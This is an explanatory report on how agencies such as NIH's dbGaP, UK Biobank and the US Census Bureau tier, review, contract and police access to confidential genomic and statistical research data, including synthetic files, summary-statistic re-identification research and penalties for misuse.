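| Tier | What the user gets | Who can use it | What the economist could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tables | Totals and averages | Anyone | Whether unemployment in the county rose |
| Public-use file | A sample of individual records with detail removed | Anyone | How people who lose their jobs fare across a large area |
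| Synthetic file | Invented records that imitate the real ones | Any researcher | Roughly how earnings change after a job loss, subject to a check on the real data |
| Restricted microdata | The real records | Approved researchers | What happened to the workers at that factory |

An agency makes a public-use file by coarsening, sampling and perturbing the real records. To coarsen a record, it replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age in place of a birth date, or a single ceiling for all very high incomes. It also coarsens locations. The American Community Survey's public files, for example, identify no area with fewer than 100,000 residents. Sampling makes matches uncertain. If an attacker finds a row in a 1% sample that fits a neighbour, it may belong to another resident who fits equally well, because the neighbour is probably not in the sample. To perturb the data, the agency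 changes some values slightly, for example by adding random amounts to ages or swapping the records of similar households in different places.

Each of these steps makes the data less useful to the researcher. If 400 people lost their jobs when the factory closed, a 1% sample would contain about four of them. Perturbation can also bias results. If an agency adds random noise to years of schooling, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of schooling, a simple estimate of how pay rises with schooling comes out at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80% of its true size, unless the researcher knows about the noise and corrects for it.

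These methods work badly for businesses. A county may have only one large steelworks, and any resident could recognise it from its industry and approximate size. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes how the US Census Bureau handled this problem in its Longitudinal Business Database, which covers business establishments with paid employees. The database draws on the Bureau's surveys and on tax files, so the confidentiality laws for both apply. The Bureau and the tax service would agree to a public version only if every record in it was synthetic.

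To make synthetic data, an agency fits a statistical model to the real records and then draws new records from the model. For businesses, it might first model how common each industry is, then how many workers a firm has given its industry, then its payroll given both. To create a record, it draws an industry in the modelled proportions, then a number of workers for a firm in that industry, then a payroll given both. The record doesn't describe an actual firm, but thousands of such records together show roughly the patterns in the model.

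Synthetic records show only the patterns built into the model that generated them. If the model predicts payroll only from industry and number of workers, synthetic firms in a state where a tax cut raised wages will show no rise. Surveys are harder to synthesize because they deliberately oversample some groups and then weight the answers to compensate. The method in *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023) first undoes the survey's design and then replaces the confidential values with simulated ones. The agency can also release several synthetic copies to make it easier for users to work out how uncertain their estimates are.

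### How well synthetic results match

Lin and Reiter (2024) state in *Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* that synthetic data do not give accurate results for every analysis. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) describes how a team tested a synthetic version of US federal employee records. The team asked outside experts and staff at the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the records, what analyses people would want to run. The experts suggested questions about trends over time and about race and gender, which the public files on individual employees omit. The staff suggested figures already available in the agency's summary data, since users would trust the synthetic file more if it reproduced them.

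The team ran each analysis on both the synthetic and the real records, and used the mismatches to improve the model. The synthetic records reproduced some patterns accurately and others less well than the team wanted. The team could make only some of the many possible checks. A synthetic file is therefore most trustworthy for the questions its makers tested, and a researcher with a new question cannot tell from the file alone whether the answer is right.

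The Census Bureau dealt with this by rerunning users' work on the real data. One of its synthetic files, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, imitates answers to the Survey of Income and Program Participation that the Bureau had linked to tax and benefit records. Users first ran their programs on a server holding the synthetic file, then asked Bureau staff to run them on the confidential one (*AuditLock*, 2026). Staff checked the results for disclosure risk before returning them. The Bureau offered the same service for its synthetic business file. Statisticians call this validation, and it gives researchers publishable results without access to the records.

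A verification server returns less. It runs the analysis on both files and reports only how close the two answers are, for example by how far their confidence intervals overlap. If the real interval runs from *L* to *U*, the synthetic one from *L′* to *U′*, and the stretch they share has length *s*, a common measure is

½ × [ *s*/(*U* − *L*) + *s*/(*U′* − *L′*) ].

If the real interval runs from 2 to 4 and the synthetic one from 3 to 5, they overlap by 1, which is half the length of each, so the measure is 0.5. A researcher who gets 0.95 can be fairly confident in the synthetic result, while one who gets 0.1 has reason to apply for the real data.

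Even this feedback can leak information. An analyst could request the overlap for all the firms in a county, request it again without the largest firm, and learn something about that firm from the change. Lin and Reiter therefore use differential privacy to add noise to the measure. In their simulations, users could still learn something useful about the quality of a synthetic result from the noisy version.

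Synthetic files with validation let people explore data and write code without an approved project, so only the final analysis uses the real records. But they work best for people who already know which variables matter, because an unexpected pattern will not appear in the synthetic file if the model that generated it left the pattern out.

### The files NIH closed and reopened

NIH gave dbGaP only two tiers, open access and controlled access (NIH, 2013). Genotypes of individual participants went into the controlled tier because they are too distinctive to publish. As few as 30 to 80 variable positions in the DNA can single out one person, according to *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*. Genomic summary results went into the open tier. These are statistics for a whole study, such as the share of patients with each variant, with no row for any individual.

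Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that a study's summary results could reveal who had taken part. They were working on how to tell whether a suspect's DNA is in a forensic sample containing traces from many people.

Suppose that 30% of the DNA copies in the general population carry the letter A at one position in the genome, and that a study has 1,000 participants. A participant with A on both her copies raises the study's expected share from 30% to 30.07%. Chance typically moves the share by about one percentage point, roughly fifteen times as much, so that position reveals almost nothing about whether she took part. But her contribution always moves the study's figures towards her DNA, while chance moves them towards it at some positions and away from it at others. Over tens of thousands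 of positions, the chance differences largely cancel and her contribution adds up.

Homer and colleagues calculate, at each position *j*,

*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|,

where *Y*ⱼ is the person's own share of the letter (0, 0.5 or 1), *P*ⱼ is the share in a reference population of similar ancestry, and *M*ⱼ is the share in the mixture or study. *D*ⱼ is positive where the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. The average of *D*ⱼ should be near zero for an outsider and above zero for a participant. To judge whether it is too high to be chance, the team multiplies it by the square root of the number of positions and divides by the standard deviation of *D*ⱼ.

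They then mixed DNA from people whose genotypes they knew. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, some with over 200, they identified every person they looked for with no false positives, even when each had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the contributors' parents and children also tested positive, so someone with only a mother's genotype could detect that her son was in the sample.

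Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, calculated that the method's power is roughly proportional to the number of independent positions divided by the number of people in the study. With 50,000 positions, that ratio is 50 for a study of 1,000 people but only 0.5 for a study of 100,000. Participants in large studies are therefore much harder to identify than those in small ones.

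NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, withdrew the open files. In *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (2009), Church, Heeney and colleagues disagreed about the decision. Bruce Weir, a biostatistician, thought the follow-up calculations confirmed that it was wise. Martin Bobrow, a medical geneticist, accepted restricted access for the time being if it did not become too burdensome, but pointed out that the method could do little harm unless an attacker already had the named person's DNA. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, opposed restrictions because they would shut out people from other fields who might make the best discoveries. He preferred to recruit volunteers who agreed from the start to full disclosure.

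The closure lasted ten years and only partly protected participants. Researchers kept publishing summary statistics in their papers, and other groups built popular public databases of them. *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization* describes a later attack by Wang and colleagues that needed only a fairly small set of statistics of the kind that papers routinely print. A scientist commenting on the NIH blog post *Accessing Genomic Summary Results* (2017) said that a cancer project had put its summary data on its own website because NIH was reluctant to host them publicly. The controls therefore slowed users of the official archive but did not keep this kind of information out of public view.

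In 2017 NIH proposed adding a "rapid access" tier between the existing two, in which users would affirm a statement about responsible use and then get the files without a committee's review. AAU, APLU and COGR's *Proposed Update to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy's Access Model* (2017), a joint letter from three associations of American universities and research institutions, supported the idea. But NIH dropped the new tier from its final policy in November 2018 and made most summary results open to everyone, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018).

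Institutions could keep a study's results under controlled access by designating the study "sensitive", for example because it covered an isolated population or a stigmatising trait. For older studies, they had until 1 May 2019 to do so or to ask for more time. If an institution did not reply, the results were opened by default, according to NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019).

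In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, Green (2018), the director of NIH's genome institute, wrote that NIH knew of no reported case in which anyone had used summary results to match a person to a study, apart from research designed to show that it was possible. Like UK Biobank's clean record, this covers only known cases. The better argument for reopening access is Bobrow's point that an attacker first needs the target's DNA. Even then, the attacker learns only which group the person belonged to. The exception for sensitive studies covers the cases where that argument fails. Studies of isolated populations are often small, so their members are easier to detect, and revealing that someone belongs to a group with a stigmatised condition is itself damaging.

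### Registered access

After most summary results became open, access to participant-level data remained limited. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* notes that committees review requests for these data manually, which is hard to scale up. In a 2009 collection of views by Church and colleagues, an international consortium of genomic studies proposed that researchers prove their status once and receive a permit for many databases. Anyone who broke the terms would lose access to all of them.

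The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a coalition that sets standards for sharing genomic data, developed a similar idea called registered access. In *Registered access*, Dyke, Linden and colleagues (2018) tie it to a person's role, such as researcher or clinician. It suits data that are too sensitive to publish but come from participants who agreed to broad use. Some AI developers' gated downloads work similarly, giving access to people who identify themselves and make certain promises.

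A user first proves their identity. Their employer confirms that they are a researcher, or a colleague who has already been confirmed this way vouches for them, which helps students who have no publications yet. Clinicians can give a licence number instead. Anyone else can ask a data access committee to assess them individually. The user then agrees to a standard set of statements, including promises to keep the data secure, to respect the limits of participants' consent and not to try to identify anyone. After that, they can access every dataset in the tier.

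Dyke and colleagues designed the credential to be reusable. A registry checks the user and issues a digitally signed statement, and a database in another country can verify the signature without repeating the paperwork. To protect the researcher's privacy, the registry passes on a code instead of a name. The Global Alliance has since developed a standard for these credentials. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* sets it out for open, registered and controlled data. *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* describes the login service of ELIXIR, Europe's shared infrastructure for life-science data, which can also carry a committee's approval of a particular request.

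The scheme depends on employers to confirm people's status correctly. Dyke and colleagues report that it is often harder to agree which organisations to trust than to check an individual. They also worry about people who change jobs or leave the profession, because a reusable credential gives access to databases until someone revokes it. Since nobody reviews the research plan, the data holder relies on the user's promise. Church's objection to the 2008 controls, that signing a form does not guarantee compliance, applies here too.

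The All of Us Research Program, NIH's collection of health and genetic data from American volunteers, applies registered access more strictly. Its public tier is open to everyone. The Registered Tier holds individual records from surveys, medical files, wearable devices and physical measurements, according to a guide from the JABSOM Health Sciences Library at the University of Hawaii. The Controlled Tier adds DNA data, further demographic details and the true dates of events, which the programme shifts in the Registered Tier. A researcher's institution must first sign an agreement with the programme. The researcher then verifies their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct, according to ORAU's *Gaining Access to the Researcher Workbench*. The Controlled Tier requires additional training and approval, and some institutions' agreements cover only the Registered Tier. Researchers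 in both tiers work on the programme's cloud platform.

This goes beyond what Dyke and colleagues proposed, since their model has no contract between the holder and the user's institution. The contract requirement has not kept researchers away. In June, NIH (2026) announced that the programme offered data on more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes, and that nearly 23,000 researchers had produced more than 1,400 papers with its data. The number of researchers combines the tiers, so it does not show how many people the Registered Tier has saved from applying for more access. Geneticists gain little from the Registered Tier, because all the DNA data are in the Controlled Tier.

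### What decides the tier

Law or consent sometimes leaves the data holder little choice of tier. Tax law helped rule out a public file of real business records in the United States, and a genomic archive has to follow what participants agreed to. NIH therefore tells researchers to state in their consent forms how they will share the data, including summary results. Those terms partly determine the tier before any data exist.

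Where the data holder can choose the tier, Dyke and colleagues would consider how easily someone could re-identify a participant and how much harm that would cause. The same statistic can therefore belong in different tiers. The share of patients with a given variant can be public for a large diabetes study, but may need controls for a study of a stigmatised illness in one remote valley. The holder also has to check what is already public, since restricting a file achieves little if journals have published most of its contents.

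A holder without a middle tier has to overprotect moderately risky material or underprotect it. NIH overprotected summary results for ten years by sending requests for them through the same process as requests for people's genomes. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies*, which covers 643 papers, lists seven studies that underprotected individual genotypes by making them freely available at some point, three of them after only a minimal application.

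A draft policy from NIH (2025) would sort material mainly by type. NIH-funded researchers would have to keep certain types of data under controlled access, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the head. They could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. For other types, institutions would consider the data's sensitivity, any limits on its use and how well it could be de-identified. NIH suggested it might advise against controls on summary results.

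A list is quick to apply, and two institutions are more likely to reach the same answer with it than with a general test of risk. NIH also wants to keep bulk data on Americans away from certain foreign governments, whether or not any one person is recognisable. But a group of neuroscientists object that the policy would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, even when no one could identify them (The Transmitter, *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy*, 2026). AMIA (2026), an association of medical informatics specialists, asked for tiers based on risk rather than fixed types of data.

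Under the draft policy, a repository that only asks users to register would not count as controlled, because someone must review each request before granting access. Data shared before the policy took effect would need only a risk assessment, but new data on the list would have to qualify for full openness to go into such a repository.

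## Reviewing applications: who decides, what is checked and how long it takes

Researchers can get material in a controlled tier only after someone has read and approved their request. NIH checks whether the research fits participants' consent. UK Biobank checks whether it is health research in the public interest, and the US Census Bureau also looks for some benefit to its own work.

### An application to dbGaP

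Students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply for controlled-access data in dbGaP themselves. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires the applicant to be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, who oversees the other people on the request and can answer for how they use the data. The applicant's university must also have registered them as a principal investigator in eRA Commons, NIH's online grants system, because applicants log in to dbGaP with that account.

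She then chooses consent groups. Some of the study's participants, for example, may have agreed to any health research and the others only to research on diabetes. She writes a research use statement of up to 2,000 characters, about 300 words, which sets out her aims, design and analysis plan and explains why the work fits the participants' consent. She adds a shorter summary for non-specialists, a list of colleagues, and the name of an IT director who can vouch for the university's computer security. For some datasets, the institution that supplied the data also requires an ethics board's approval before she can submit the application.

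The application goes first to the university's signing official, who can legally bind the university and usually works in its research grants office. If the official approves it, it goes to NIH's data access committees. Some committees serve a single NIH institute, others serve several institutes with similar interests, and a few handle one large project such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, according to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*. A project that draws on several studies may therefore need decisions from several committees.

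The committee compares her statement with the limits on each consent group. Participants who agreed to any health research have consented to research on depression, so the committee can approve her request for that group. It should refuse the request for the diabetes-only group or send it back for revision. She can then drop that group, or restrict her plan for it to diabetes, and resubmit. According to dbGaP, this kind of mismatch is a common reason for rejection. Once the committee approves a request, dbGaP publishes her name, institution and research statement on the study's page, where participants can see who is using their data and why.

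The committee checks only whether participants agreed to the kind of research proposed, not whether the research is original, well designed or likely to succeed.

### An application to UK Biobank

All UK Biobank participants gave the same broad consent, so its reviewers don't have to match applications to consent groups. Participants agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or in industry, could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. Reviewers therefore have to judge what counts as health research and what serves the public.

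UK Biobank's checks start with the institution, which must show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Individual researchers must belong to a recognised research organisation. The access team checks their backgrounds and uses software to check every institution and researcher against sanctions lists.

An approved institution can then propose a project. It summarises the research, confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest, says which tier of data it needs, and describes any new variables it will create. The project is reviewed by UK Biobank's epidemiologists and by Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford whose director also attends Access Committee meetings. The committee refers some applications to UK Biobank's ethics advisers or to a panel of participants. The institution does not need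 its own ethics approval, because UK Biobank's covers the project, but it must sign UK Biobank's standard contract before its researchers can see any data.

UK Biobank has become more flexible over time about what counts as a project. When the collection opened in 2012, researchers asked for specific data to answer a question they had stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, the Access Committee began to accept exploratory projects, in which researchers search widely without a fixed hypothesis. Much genetics research works this way, and applications from abroad rose substantially. But a broader project description rules out fewer uses of the data. If a team has approval to look for causes of heart disease, hardly any analysis would clearly fall outside its project.

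UK Biobank partly makes up for this by later comparing publications and patents with the approved project and checking whether the registered researchers are among the authors. The Oversight Committee's report for UK Biobank says, without giving a number, that some researchers have used the data for health research outside their approved project, for work that was not health research, or for purposes that their own country allowed but UK Biobank's contract did not.

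Participants can lose trust in a data holder because of the applications it approves. Press reports that insurance companies had used UK Biobank led 31 participants to withdraw, and reports about researchers in China led 166 to do so. By comparison, there were 158 confirmed withdrawals in the first month after the April 2026 incident, with another 109 participants still undecided. Some participants evidently object to users whom UK Biobank approved under its rules and with participants' general consent.

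The Oversight Committee recommended an end-to-end review of these procedures, including how UK Biobank oversees applications. One risk it listed was that the charity might approve institutions or register researchers it should have turned away. The chair of the Access Committee, Michael Ferguson, was one of the Oversight Committee's five members, so outside reviewers would be better placed to judge past decisions. The recommendation allows for external help "as may be required".

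As of November 2026, researchers could not start new UK Biobank projects. UK Biobank said in its guidance that it was giving priority to researchers with existing projects and aimed to reopen applications late in the year.

### An application to the Research Data Centers

An economist who wants confidential federal statistics fills in a common application form, and the agency that holds the records reviews the proposal. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 required the statistical agencies to adopt the form, along with shared criteria, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal.

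The Census Bureau may swear in outsiders only to help with its own work, so a project that uses its records must benefit the Bureau's programmes, for example by improving its understanding of errors in a survey. Applicants also undergo a background check before taking the oath that gives them Special Sworn Status.

The same proposal could therefore pass under one system and fail under another. A geneticist studying ancient migration might get dbGaP data from participants who agreed to any kind of research. She would have to show UK Biobank that the study was health research, and explain to the Census Bureau what the Bureau would gain.

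### What the checks cover

Reviewers check four things about an applicant: identity, affiliation, purpose and competence. dbGaP and UK Biobank rely on different evidence for each.

| Check | dbGaP | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account that the university has registered with NIH | A background check and a search of sanctions lists |
| Affiliation | A permanent post, and approval by a university official | A recognised research organisation with a record in health research |
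| Purpose | Fit with participants' consent | Health-related research in the public interest |
| Competence | Seniority | The institution's record, and compulsory training for users of the platform |

Competence gets the least direct scrutiny. NIH's seniority rule relies on the kind of job title that Desai and colleagues distrust. The rule makes more sense as a way to assign responsibility than as a test of competence, because a permanent employee with authority over a laboratory is easier to hold to account than a trainee who may leave within a year.

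NIH does not vet many of the people who will do the analysis. dbGaP's instructions tell applicants to list colleagues with official appointments, but generally not the students and technical staff they supervise. UK Biobank requires every user to register, but people got round this rule in the April 2026 incident by using borrowed accounts.

None of these checks can establish whether an applicant is telling the truth about the project. A dishonest applicant can read the consent limits that dbGaP publishes for every study, along with the approved statements of earlier applicants, and write a proposal that fits them. Reviewers also take the applicant's computer security largely on trust. Since January 2025, NIH has required both the investigator and the signing official to attest that the data will be secure, which may make them more careful, but the committee sees only their signed statements.

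### Excluding whole countries

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April, barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories starting on 4 April, regardless of the project or the person applying. NIH based the ban on an executive order and a Justice Department rule meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from these governments.

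The ban also applied to researchers who already had approval. An NIH spokesperson said the agency was ending their remaining projects, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The repositories cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health, substance abuse and adolescent brain development. Scientists in China had made heavy use of one, a database of cancer statistics.

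UK Biobank, by contrast, had not excluded China, though it screened for sanctions and discussed certain categories of applicant with the British government's security advisers. It had promised participants that it would treat British and foreign researchers alike, and in 2019 it held a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese scientists to apply.

The April 2026 incident gives NIH's approach some support. UK Biobank traced the listings to hospitals in China that had passed its checks, and a ban like NIH's would have kept them out. It would also have excluded every Chinese team that followed the rules. A country ban is easy to apply because it depends only on an address, but for that reason it does nothing about a dishonest researcher at an institution in a permitted country.

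### How long it takes and how much work it is

dbGaP puts the average committee review at two weeks. That does not include the time the application spends with the signing official, whom applicants may have to chase.

Review times also vary between committees, which the average does not show. When NIH (2017) asked for comments on dbGaP's procedures, Manish Gala of Massachusetts General Hospital replied on 21 February 2017 that several committees decided within one to three business days. The National Cancer Institute's committee had recently taken two months for both new requests and renewals, although its charter allowed 21 business days. He suggested giving applicants temporary access when waits became that long. This is one researcher's account from almost ten years ago, so it shows that waits varied widely but not how long they are today.

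Others complained more about the effort than the wait. Russ Altman of Stanford called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out. He said that requesting data left students and postdoctoral researchers worn out and discouraged, and that some of the difficulty came from the need to honour old consent forms. Haixu Tang of Indiana University found the first application acceptable but the yearly renewal "a bit painful" because it involved the university's administration each time. Heping Zhang of Yale wanted one committee to handle renewals for people who used several datasets.

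NIH (2026) estimates a much lighter workload, with an investigator needing 45 minutes to complete a request and a signing official 30 minutes to review it. It estimates that renewing or closing a request takes the investigator 15 minutes and the official 18. An investigator making the average of four new requests a year would spend about three hours on them.

NIH's estimate of three hours probably differs from Altman's description because NIH took its times from simulations of the forms. These are unlikely to include weeks spent waiting for a signature, a search for a study whose consent terms fit, or a second attempt after a refusal. Nobody commented on the estimates when NIH published them for consultation in July 2025, but the people with the strongest views on dbGaP may not read such notices.

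NIH's estimate of the total burden, which includes the work of depositing data, has fallen from 158,776 hours a year to 9,784. NIH attributes the fall to fewer applicants and to a drop in the average number of requests per investigator from ten to four.

NIH is also replacing the application system, and some of the changes address the old complaints. Collaborators at different universities used to file separate applications with identical research statements, but can now sign a single application. Investigators whose projects have not changed can use a shorter renewal.

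UK Biobank's staff also spend much of their time on access questions. Researchers normally send them about 750 queries a week, of which roughly 260 (35%) concern applications and registration.

### What the approval rate shows

In undated slides about its 2014 genomic data policy, NIH reported that it had approved 20,272 of the 30,374 requests for dbGaP data made since 2007, or two thirds. Approving nearly every request would raise doubts about whether committees review them at all, but the available figures do not show approval on that scale. By 1 July 2018, approvals had reached 42,292, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, which does not give a matching number of requests.

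Two thirds of requests is not the same as two thirds of applicants. The remaining third may include requests that a committee had not yet decided, as well as those it had sent back or refused. Applicants can also correct a mismatch and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt has a two-thirds chance and that everyone who fails tries again. The share of applicants who have succeeded after *k* attempts is then

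1 − (1/3)^*k*,

which is 89% after two attempts and 96% after three. A committee could turn down a third of the requests it receives and still let nearly everyone in eventually.

Even a very high approval rate would not prove that the committees are careless, because unsuitable applicants tend to drop out earlier, and those who remain should mostly be people whom a careful committee would approve. A junior researcher cannot apply, and a signing official can return a weak application. dbGaP also prompts applicants to compare their plans with the consent limits when they choose datasets, when they confirm the choice and just before they submit, so they can remove any dataset that does not fit their research.

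This explanation works for honest applicants but sheds little light on dishonest ones, who also learn from the prompts what to write. Committees would catch nobody if no applicants were lying, but also if they could not detect the lies. Refusals do not settle the question, because they usually occur when the proposed use does not match the consent given for the data, and an applicant with bad intentions would take care to avoid that mismatch.

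A committee that decides in a day may have properly checked a 300-word statement against a short list of limits, but it could hardly have looked into the applicant's past as well. So the record is consistent with competent review of consent, which is the job NIH gave its committees. It doesn't show that they can detect bad faith.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the approval figures. A data holder could compare published research with the original proposals, as UK Biobank does, and report how often the two differ. It could also send its reviewers fake applications with hidden faults and count how many they catch.

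### Proposed changes at NIH

Under standards that NIH (2025) issued in September 2025, repositories that use federal employees to review requests must adopt common access procedures. A repository that cannot comply may close access until it can, move its data to one that complies, or recommend that NIH lift the controls on particular data. The access procedures were due to take effect on 1 November 2025, but NIH (2026) later listed the date as 27 January 2026, with the transparency standards to follow in the autumn.

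NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy of December 2025 sets out which data to keep under controlled access. It would extend this kind of review to repositories that now only register their users. NIH presents it as a single set of expectations for all its institutes.

NIH published the 142 comments it received as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that scientists in poorer institutions could not readily meet the federal security requirements that come with controlled data. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, San Diego, leads studies whose data thousands of approved investigators use each year. She supports protecting participants' privacy, but argues that the government wrote the required security standard for information that could affect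 national security, and that it is too demanding for de-identified research data.

Their objection matters for the fairness of review. If a university cannot meet the standard, its IT director cannot honestly vouch for its computers, and its researchers are shut out before any committee considers their work. The approval rate would not include these researchers.

The comment period closed on 18 March 2026. The proposals were still under consideration in November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules.

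## Binding the recipient: agreements and penalties

Applicants to NIH accept its terms of use when they submit a data request, while UK Biobank sends its contract after approving the project. These terms matter most where researchers take a copy of the data away, because the data holder then depends largely on researchers to keep their promises. The US Census Bureau, whose researchers mostly work in its secure rooms, can also rely on criminal law.

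### NIH's Data Use Certification

The Data Use Certification is an agreement between the investigator, her institution and NIH. It starts on the day the committee approves the request. When the investigator renews or closes the project at the end of its year, she reports how she used the data, what she published, any resulting inventions, and any violations and what she did about them. If she closes the project, she must also destroy the data.

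The researcher may use the data only for the project she described. She must submit a new request to study a new question, and an amendment to add a dataset or colleague. The agreement text in force since January 2025 also requires her institution to certify that the project description is truthful. This gives NIH clear grounds to act if a lie is discovered, though it won't help a committee detect one.

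The investigator may not share the data, or data derived from them, with anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written approval, and she may never sell them. A collaborator at another university must get approval through that university, and the two can then exchange the files securely. If she changes jobs, she has to close the project and apply again, because her old employer is no longer responsible for her conduct.

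The recipient also promises not to identify or contact participants, and not to generate anything that would make them easy to recognise, such as a picture of a face. Even without the contract, US law would put everyone who receives a copy of the data under a Certificate of Confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose identifiable information about a participant in court or legislative proceedings without that person's consent.

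The institution and the investigator must notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying a leak or any violation of the terms. Within three business days, the institution must follow up with a written report that gives the date and nature of the event, the remedy and a timetable. NIH may also investigate, and the users agree to cooperate.

A reporting deadline that starts when someone identifies an incident does not cover incidents that nobody notices. Institutions also have a reason not to report the incidents they do find, because NIH can immediately suspend their access to all of its controlled genomic data, not just the dataset concerned. NIH reduces this disincentive a little by warning of "further compliance measures" only for repeated violations or a failure to respond. An institution that promptly reports a first mistake can therefore hope for lenient treatment, though NIH does not promise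 it.

### UK Biobank's Material Transfer Agreement

Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), an institution has 90 days after approval to sign and pay, and it cannot negotiate the terms. Projects normally run for three years. The institution can request any number of extensions, each lasting one to three years and requiring another payment.

The institution may not give, sell or disclose the data to anyone unauthorised. It may hire an outside firm to do a defined piece of computing, but it must first assess the firm's past handling of data and then sign a written contract with it. UK Biobank gives Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data, as an example of a firm that would not qualify.

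UK Biobank also gives institutions 24 hours to report a security incident, including a suspected "near miss", and they may not wait for the full facts. They may not announce the incident or tell a regulator without UK Biobank's written consent, unless the law requires it. This prevents confused announcements during an investigation, but it also gives UK Biobank much of the control over when the public finds out.

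UK Biobank requires the principal investigator to report on the project every year and confirm that it complies with the agreement. If the report is late, the institution and its collaborators cannot download data or use the platform until it arrives. After three months, UK Biobank may end the agreement or bar the institution or the investigator from applying again. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, each institution must also verify that everyone with access is properly registered. An investigator could confirm this in good faith without knowing that a student is using a colleague's login.

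Under the 2022 wording of its agreement, UK Biobank can audit an institution at most once a year, and only when it reasonably believes that a security breach or other serious incident has occurred. It pays for the audit unless it finds a material failing. After the April 2026 incident, the Oversight Committee recommended risk-based audits to check whether institutions had deleted old copies of data. The committee wrote that the agreement allows these audits, but under the 2022 clause UK Biobank would probably have to argue that a failure to confirm deletion is itself a serious incident.

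UK Biobank requires researchers to try to publish their findings within six months of the project's end and to send it a copy at least two weeks before publication. NIH encourages publication but does not require it. Within six months after publication, researchers using UK Biobank must return the data and code behind the findings in a form that other researchers can use, or agree with UK Biobank to make them available themselves. The researchers' institution owns its findings and may patent a drug or diagnostic test that comes out of them, but it may not patent the links between genes and traits.

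### Who answers for a breach

The principal investigator on a UK Biobank project signs the contract only to confirm that she has "read and understood" it, and is not a party to it. Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012), the investigator was a party alongside the institution. The 2022 version makes the institution responsible for the actions of the investigator, her colleagues and its contractors as if they were its own. It is not responsible for collaborators at other institutions, which sign their own agreements. If a student sells a file, UK Biobank's claim under the contract is against the university.

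NIH makes the investigator a party to the agreement. The students and staff she supervises also become approved users, although most of them have signed nothing with NIH. The institution accepts responsibility for making sure they review and agree to the terms.

Holders have good reasons to contract with institutions. A university has money, an IT department and power over its employees, and it will still exist after a student leaves. But the person who decides whether to copy a file does not face the contractual penalty directly.

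UK Biobank and a recipient institution normally cap their liability to each other at the project's access fees. The cap does not apply if the institution shares data without authority, tries to identify participants or causes a security incident, so it could then owe UK Biobank far more. Participants cannot sue under the agreement, because only the parties can enforce it. NIH sets no damages and asks for no indemnity. Each party is liable for what its own activities cause, so NIH's main penalty under its agreement is withdrawing access.

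Researchers who use census records in a Research Data Center take an oath that makes them personally liable. Under section 214 of Title 13 of the US Code, a person who has sworn to protect census information and then discloses it faces up to five years in prison. The section sets the fine at $5,000, but general federal sentencing law raises the maximum to $250,000. The penalties still apply after a person leaves the work. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act sets the same maximum penalties for confidential data that other federal agencies collect for statistical purposes.

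Britain has similar penalties for some researchers. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, a person who knowingly or recklessly makes an unlawful disclosure of personal information supplied for research can go to prison for up to two years. UK Biobank does not supply its data under that Act, so its users face the general law. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls them, and to offer such data for sale. Section 171 makes it a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without consent. The only penalty under either section is a fine.

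### Which penalties holders have used

The table compares the penalties available with what UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported in June 2026 about the response to that April's incident.

| Penalty | Who can impose it | Use after the April 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | NIH or UK Biobank | Letters to the institutions linked to the listings |
| Suspension | NIH or UK Biobank | The whole platform, for every user, as a precaution |
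| Ban on a person or institution | UK Biobank, for an indefinite period; NIH can revoke access | Four Chinese hospitals and the investigators involved |
| Loss of funding | The researcher's funder, which UK Biobank may inform | None reported |
| Damages | An English court, if UK Biobank sues | None reported |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors and, in Britain, the data protection regulator | A criminal enquiry, with no charge reported |

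Holders can suspend or ban an institution without going to court, and with less evidence than a lawsuit would require. UK Biobank banned two of the hospitals while it still had no clear explanation of how codes from their project had ended up in a listing. It said it might revisit that decision after the investigation.

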